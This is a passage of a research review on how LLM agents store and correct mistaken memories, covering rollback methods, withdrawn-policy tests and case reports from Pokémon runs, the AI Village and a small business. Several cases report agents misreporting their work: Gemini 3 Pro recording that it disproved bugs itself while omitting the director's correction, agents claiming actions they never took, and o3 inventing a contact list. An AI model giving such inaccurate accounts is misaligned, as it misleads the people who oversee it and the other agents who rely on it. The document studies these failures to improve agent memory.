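The agent then runs the tests with version 3 and they pass, which contradicts $A$. Removing $A$ leaves the first note with no support, so it goes OUT. The second note, the broader rule, keeps the label $\{\{E\}\}$ and stays IN because the maintainers' decision still justifies it. Without that decision, the broader rule would also go OUT, but it survived when the engineer deleted only the original line.

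This works only if the store records that the note was based on $A$, and the coding agent recorded no such link. It is also harder to tell what a model's conclusion depended on than what follows from a logical rule. *MemShift* (2026) points out that a list of what the model read is only an approximation, because the model may not have used all of it.

### Tracing what a memory led to

Few agent systems can undo the effects of a bad entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 had any rollback mechanism.

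One way to record dependencies is to treat everything in the model's input as a parent of whatever it writes. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) added this to Mem0 in about 140 lines of code. Another is to have a model extract the reasons for each memory from the conversation, as in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026).

The first method, deleting everything derived from a forgotten source, can erase far too much. In a test reported in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), forgetting 1 percent of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73 percent of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 percent when it had summarised four turns at a time. Retracting a mistake therefore erases far fewer other memories when each memory is written from a small piece of evidence. *Forget the Lineage* also repairs some of the loss by having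 the model write new summaries from the surviving material.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied truth maintenance to 100 short cases, each with six memories and one new piece of evidence. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, for example, the system marks the old address "superseded" and may mark memories that relied on it "needs verification" or "historical only". It answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative. A system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past.

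Most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact. Without the step that passes changes on to dependent memories, the system made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The researchers had supplied the links between memories. The store held only six memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway, and the test is weak evidence about large stores.

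In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied repair after an agent has acted on a bad memory. They created 150 failed runs in shopping, travel and customer support, and gave each repair method a list of the faulty memories. Their method deletes those memories, uses recorded dependencies to find the steps they affected, and keeps any step that has other support. It then reruns only the affected steps needed for the final answer.

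The researchers also used the repaired store to ask the agent the last question again and see whether the failure returned. The last column of the table gives the share of all cases that were corrected and stayed correct.

| Repair method | Corrected at first | Failure returned | Corrected and stayed correct | Model calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
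| Delete the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Have a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Following dependencies corrected the most answers at first, but letting a model decide what to repair produced more lasting corrections. Rerunning nearly the whole task did best, but it used about four times as many model calls as rerunning selected steps. Failures from outdated memories were the hardest to repair, and 78.1 percent of them returned under the selective method.

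This benchmark hardly tested the retraction of derived memories. The method considered 143 of them and withdrew none, keeping 141 because they had other support. Its standard was lenient because one unaffected source was enough to keep a memory, even if that source supported only part of it. The coding agent had merged its note about version 2 with several other lines into a broader rule, which might pass this check if any of those other lines was sound.

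Some effects of a stored mistake lie outside the memory store. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that withdraws beliefs that depend on a retracted one and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It logs an obligation to reverse any action that someone can still reverse, and it logs other effects, such as a refund that has already gone out, as irreversible. The system repairs only items whose origin it recorded.

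*ChronoMem* (2026) restores the whole memory store to an earlier state. This is simpler because it needs no record of dependencies, but it also discards everything correct that the agent has learned since then. That may be acceptable when someone finds the mistake within minutes, but the coding agent would lose weeks of notes.

### Changing memories when the agent retrieves them

Neuroscientists call it reconsolidation when recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to change. Recall also seems like a good time to correct an agent's notes, since a false entry matters most when the agent reads it. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on reconsolidation, but the system changes only the links between memories, not their content.

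After each question, a model can add, strengthen or weaken links between the memories it has just used. A link has a weight of up to 1, and the model gives each change a confidence $c$. When it weakens a link, the new weight is:

$$w' = w - c\,(w - w_{\min})$$

With a starting weight of 0.5, a minimum of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.5, the link's weight falls to 0.3. Strengthening moves the weight towards 1 in the same way.

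This step raised accuracy from 73.96 to 75.97 percent on one benchmark of long conversations and from 62.98 to 65.11 percent on another. The gains are modest, and neither benchmark measured whether the system corrected false entries. The step might even make the note about version 2 easier to find, because the agent uses the note in sessions that succeed.

### Deleting an entry or marking it as withdrawn

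Several systems mark an old entry as invalid instead of deleting it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such marks protect an agent. They gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked nine models to make decisions the policies covered. In one case, the old policy let an agent release software after one reviewer approved it.

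Two of the systems returned entries clearly marked as withdrawn, although one, Mem0, did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. Both ranked the withdrawn policy above its replacement every time. The models took the unsafe action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials, and in 81 percent of the trials where their instructions did not separately forbid it.

The marks failed because the systems stored them in a separate field and passed only the text of each policy to the models. Telling the models to ignore outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent, since nothing in the text showed which policies were outdated. When the researchers filtered out withdrawn entries before passing anything to the models, the rate fell to zero.

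This shows that marking an error in the database helps only if the store acts on the mark or the agent reads it. It doesn't contradict the earlier prediction that marking errors reduces their harm, because that prediction concerns marks the reader can see.

A filter can also remove the wrong entry. Shen and colleagues built one that looks for conflicting policies even when neither is marked. An early version assumed the first search result was the newer policy. On one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100 percent. When the later version cannot tell which policy is newer, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

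### What an agent loses by forgetting

If the coding agent erased every trace of its mistake, it could make the mistake again. The next time the settings file went missing, the same notice would appear above the same error, and the agent would have no record that it had already ruled out that explanation. De Kleer's system avoids this by keeping a list of "no-goods", which are assumptions that have led to contradictions. *Drake* (2014) explains that they stop the program from reaching the same contradiction again. The earlier experiments in which agents did worse without their records of failure also suggest that such a list would be useful.

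*The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, a 2026 paper, suggests keeping a list of failed repairs too, so that the agent returns to them in later revisions. An agent that corrected its note but could not remove the substitute code would still have a record that the code needed attention.

Deletion also destroys evidence. An engineer who wants to know why the agent avoided version 3 for several weeks needs the original note, its date and the runs that used it. The repair method of Wang, Yu and colleagues moves derived memories that lose their support to a separate archive, which an auditor can read but the agent cannot retrieve from. The agent could archive the note about version 2 in the same way and put a correction in the active store: "The tests pass with version 3. The first failure came from a missing settings file." The correction would then be available when the misleading notice next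 appeared, and the agent would not have to read the false claim as advice.

An archive should not keep information that someone has a right to have erased, such as a user's medical details. *Forget the Lineage* reports that Mem0's delete command writes the old text of a memory into a separate history database. That copy would help the engineer, but a user who asked for the deletion would probably not expect a copy to exist.

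## Reports from agents in long use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the mistakes or chose the tasks. A few agents have run for weeks or months in public projects or in a business, writing their own notes. People who watched them have described several mistakes that got into those notes and stayed there.

### The cave Claude thought it had crossed

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to play *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s video game in which the player explores towns and caves and fights battles with a team of creatures. At each step, Claude received a screenshot and some data from the game, then chose which buttons to press.

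Mills, in *The Blackout Strategy*, explains how Claude's memory worked. Claude's input contained its last several actions. Every so often, it summarized these and saved the summary to a file. It could create any number of files and load them when needed, and it kept files on its strategy, goals, progress and current surroundings. A second copy of the model acted as a critic and stepped in when the first seemed to be going wrong.

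While playing Pokémon, Claude had to cross a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. Partway through, all of Claude's Pokémon fainted, so the game returned it to the last healing centre it had visited, which was in front of the cave. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side and added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements. Claude also deleted all its notes on the cave, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.

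After that, whenever Claude was in Mt. Moon, it assumed that it had gone back in by mistake. It wrote a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and lost battles on purpose at least eight times in a row to get out. Each time, it woke up at the healing centre and counted this as a success. The critic agreed that Claude had already crossed the cave.

This resembles error reproduction, because the stored mistake led to new experiences that seemed to confirm it. Losing a battle always returns the player to the same place, so Claude could not tell from the result that it was wrong. The invented coding agent had the same problem because its tests passed under either version of the library.

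Claude took a little under three days in total to get through the cave. One viewer credited the critic, which eventually detected that Claude was going in circles. Mills adds that Claude took a little over three days to cross the same cave on its first run, which used a simpler set-up. The false entry explains why Claude kept losing on purpose, but it is not clear that the entry slowed the run overall.

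Claude's instructions may have made the mistake harder to correct. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, by michaelyliu6, quotes Anthropic as saying that it included reminders such as "don't trust your own knowledge, use the knowledge base". Claude had learned a lot about the game from published guides, including where Cerulean City is, but it was instructed to rely on its notes instead. A reader of Mills's post suggested describing the plan to Claude with as little other context as possible and asking whether it made sense. Nobody seems to have tried this on the blackout strategy, but it would at least have kept the false notes out of the check.

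### Context poisoning in Gemini's summaries

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar trouble when Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game. Every 100 turns, the system replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries. Gemini also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same input and checked for mistakes. Ordinary software kept a map of the places Gemini had explored.

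In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants a special item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini confused the two versions several times and spent "many, many hours" trying to find the Tea or give it to the guard.

The report calls the worst cases "context poisoning". In these cases, false information about the game gets into many parts of the input, such as the goals and summaries, and can take a very long time to correct. A model that checks its summary against its goals may find the same mistake in both.

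The second copy of Gemini was an unreliable safeguard, and some of the fixations came from it. Both copies read the same input, so any false summary could mislead both. Claude's critic had also endorsed a false belief before it helped end the loop.

Gemini's mistake about the Tea came from its training, not its notes. For a second run, the developer told Gemini to play like a newcomer and ignore its prior knowledge of the game. This seems to have prevented several similar mistakes, but it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge. As with Clive Wearing's diary, clearing the summaries alone might not have helped, because Gemini could have recalled the Tea from its training again.

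Claude's mistake about the cave was different because it came from misreading an event in the game, and knowledge from training could have corrected it. Telling a model to distrust what it already knows may therefore help with some mistakes but prolong mistakes like this one.

### Better note-taking, and bad notes that lasted longer

According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, published in December 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but rarely seemed to read them. Claude Opus 4.5 read its notes much more consistently, and if it wrote down how to do something, it could do it again. But a single wrong assumption in a note could still "crater progress for days". The post compares Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia who constantly writes notes.

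Some of Opus 4.5's notes helped its run and others harmed it. On its first visit to an area called the Safari Zone, the model left behind an item that it would need near the end of the game. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* describes how it later realised this and went back, which many earlier models could not have done. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* explains that its stored notes helped it find the place quickly.

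The same model spent 112,000 steps over several months in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. It could not work out which switch controlled which barrier, and it kept writing down wrong conclusions. It finally found the key it needed, but the people watching thought this was mostly luck.

Deleting notes caused problems too. A viewer who commented on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* recalled that Opus 4.6 had written down what a certain floor switch looked like. The note helped with later puzzles until Opus deleted it while tidying its memory.

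Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. By then, Hershey had removed the critic and given Claude a way to save screenshots. In one town, Claude mistook the healing centre for a shop because of its blue roof. When it later saw the real shop, it used a saved screenshot to work out which building was which. A screenshot can preserve details that a model did not write down, but the post attributes the win mostly to better vision. Anthropic has since showcased Claude Fable 5 finishing the game with vision alone (qingze, *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*). The obstacles that stopped earlier models are therefore a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

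### An agent that blamed its tools

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work towards goals such as organising an event and talk to each other in a group chat. Each agent has its own computer and a memory text that it updates and condenses. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that the agents found a 7,500-character limit that applied only when they had to shorten their memories.

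Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025. Kozobarich and Horwitz, regular viewers with no connection to the project, describe Gemini's behaviour in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Gemini often reported its own mistakes with the computer as software bugs. It gave the supposed bugs dramatic names and once led the other agents in a week of debugging that documented 26 of them.

The project's director then told the agents that the problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory that the bugs were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". The amnesia experiments suggest that an explicit correction like this should help. But during a later chess tournament, Gemini again reported "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew.

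In 2026, Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed to prove an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the staff asked the other agents to help. Gemini proposed dismantling its firewall to defeat the adversary. The others urged it not to, and several suggested that it had misread the situation. Once it followed their advice and stopped using outdated tools, it found that everything worked.

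The conversation took nine minutes. Gemini's memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and a week later. But the staff found that Gemini was no better at its tasks and now blamed bugs instead of an adversary.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page about the agent, suggests that the habit continued. In November 2026, Gemini reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing method was flawed. According to the page, Gemini also retracted the manifesto, but the retraction "didn't hold for long". This could be a different retraction from the one in *Saving Gemini*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the page's summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

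If the summary is broadly right, the memory was only part of the problem. Correcting an entry can remove one false belief, but a model that tends to blame its tools will soon produce another. A note listing steps to take before reporting a bug, such as repeating the action or asking another agent to try it, might have been more useful to Gemini.

Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model in the same project, stored a false account of how it was corrected. When the director explained that the bugs it had found were probably its own mistakes, it asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them. The volunteer could not. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing, and left out the director's part. The stored conclusion was correct, but anyone who later relied on the entry, including the agent, would overestimate how well the agent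 catches its own mistakes.

False beliefs also spread between agents. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Claude models gradually accepted the stories about bugs and stopped attempting some tasks. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes AI Digest's account of an earlier case, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent accepted that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. Correcting one agent's memory would not be enough in such a case, because the others may have stored the same claim.

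Other agents can also catch a mistake if they check it against something outside the conversation. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a Claude Opus model that believed it had replied to a reader's comment about gullibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment and could not find it, and Opus then realised it might have imagined the exchange. Sonnet counted this as the fourth time that day that an agent had reported doing something it had not done.

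### State files in a small business

Takase's *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen AI agents for jobs such as maintaining its website and managing customer relationships. Each agent read a "session-state" file at the start of every session and updated it at the end. Nine of these files had grown to between 9 and 122 kilobytes. Takase's first search missed the largest one because it was in an unexpected folder.

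Takase emptied an agent's file because it contained outdated information. In the same session, the agent still repeated an old line from the file three times as a confident, wrong answer. Each time, the mistake was corrected by checking the original source. The agent had probably read the line before Takase emptied the file, in which case the text was still in its input. Someone who deletes a false note may therefore also need to restart the session.

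Emptying one file also made old material more likely to build up in another. Another agent's session-state file shrank to 2 kilobytes, but its status file, which the agent also read at every startup, had grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions. Takase concluded that every file an agent reads at startup needs a rule for removing old material.

Over about twenty sessions, a third agent's status file turned into a log of the agent's mistakes and corrections. The agent read this file first every time, and the person supervising it found the agent hesitant and defensive. Takase suspects that the log caused the hesitation, which led to more corrections and a longer log. This is one person's impression of one agent, but it suggests that marking errors may have a drawback. A correction may be useful beside the claim it corrects but unhelpful in a long list that the agent reads before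 unrelated work.

Takase also suspects that agents write poor notes at the end of a session, when their input may exceed 300,000 tokens. But that is also when an agent has the most information about what happened, so the business lets it write the note and has an agent in a fresh session decide what to keep. Current information now stays in its original source, where agents look it up when they need it. Lasting lessons go into a separate set of rules, and the business can recover anything deleted by mistake through version control, which saves every earlier state of a file.

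That system needed supervision too. Deleting a file could destroy lessons saved nowhere else, and 14 lessons piled up in one temporary holding area because no one moved them. Takase measured the files' size but did not run a controlled test of the harm they caused, so the report is better evidence of what a neglected store looks like than of which remedy works.

Some commercial tools also leave developers to check and prune an agent's memory themselves. The commands in Anthropic's memory tool do not check whether an entry is true. Anthropic suggests clearing out unread files, but this would not have removed any of Takase's overgrown files.

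### Separating memory from judgement

These cases show that agents store their own mistakes and act on them outside benchmarks. It is less clear how much of the harm came from memory, because Claude misread where it had woken up before it wrote anything down, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept finding new bugs after it had corrected its notes.

An agent can also fail even when its note is correct. qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* describes Claude playing a Pokémon game without having read a guide to it. Claude noted that it needed to find a chef at the healing centre on a particular island. It had already stood in front of a building there that it thought looked like a healing centre, but instead of going back, it returned to an enemy base. Better memory checks would not have helped, because the note was accurate.

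The two causes are easier to separate in a game than in most settings, because researchers can save the game and replay it from the same point. They could start Claude many times at the entrance to Mt. Moon, with the false entry "cleared Mt. Moon" in its notes in half of the runs. If Claude lost battles on purpose about equally often with and without the entry, the entry would not be the main cause. Xiong and colleagues used the same logic when they replaced stored driving paths with correct ones.

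The cases also cannot show how common such mistakes are. People write about failures that are easy to notice and fun to describe, such as an agent repeatedly knocking out its own team. They may not notice when a coding agent writes a clumsy substitute because of a false note, especially if the tests pass. The GovMem review of real coding records cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because many of its entries were selected for looking suspicious.

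Even well-known incidents can be hard to reconstruct. Mills places the blackout strategy in Claude's second streamed run, while Engadget places it in the third and describes it as one of Claude's more novel solutions. For *On Getting Unstuck*, the writer asked Claude Opus 4.7 about the runs, and it said a common theme was false beliefs that Claude had written down. This reading is reasonable, but Opus 4.7 had no memory of the earlier models' runs and was probably relying on what people had written about them.

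To estimate how often agents store mistakes, researchers would need to randomly sample entries from many agents' memories and compare them with the original logs. They would also need to record whether each false entry changed what the agent did. The companies that run these agents could do this most easily, if they keep the logs and their users agree.
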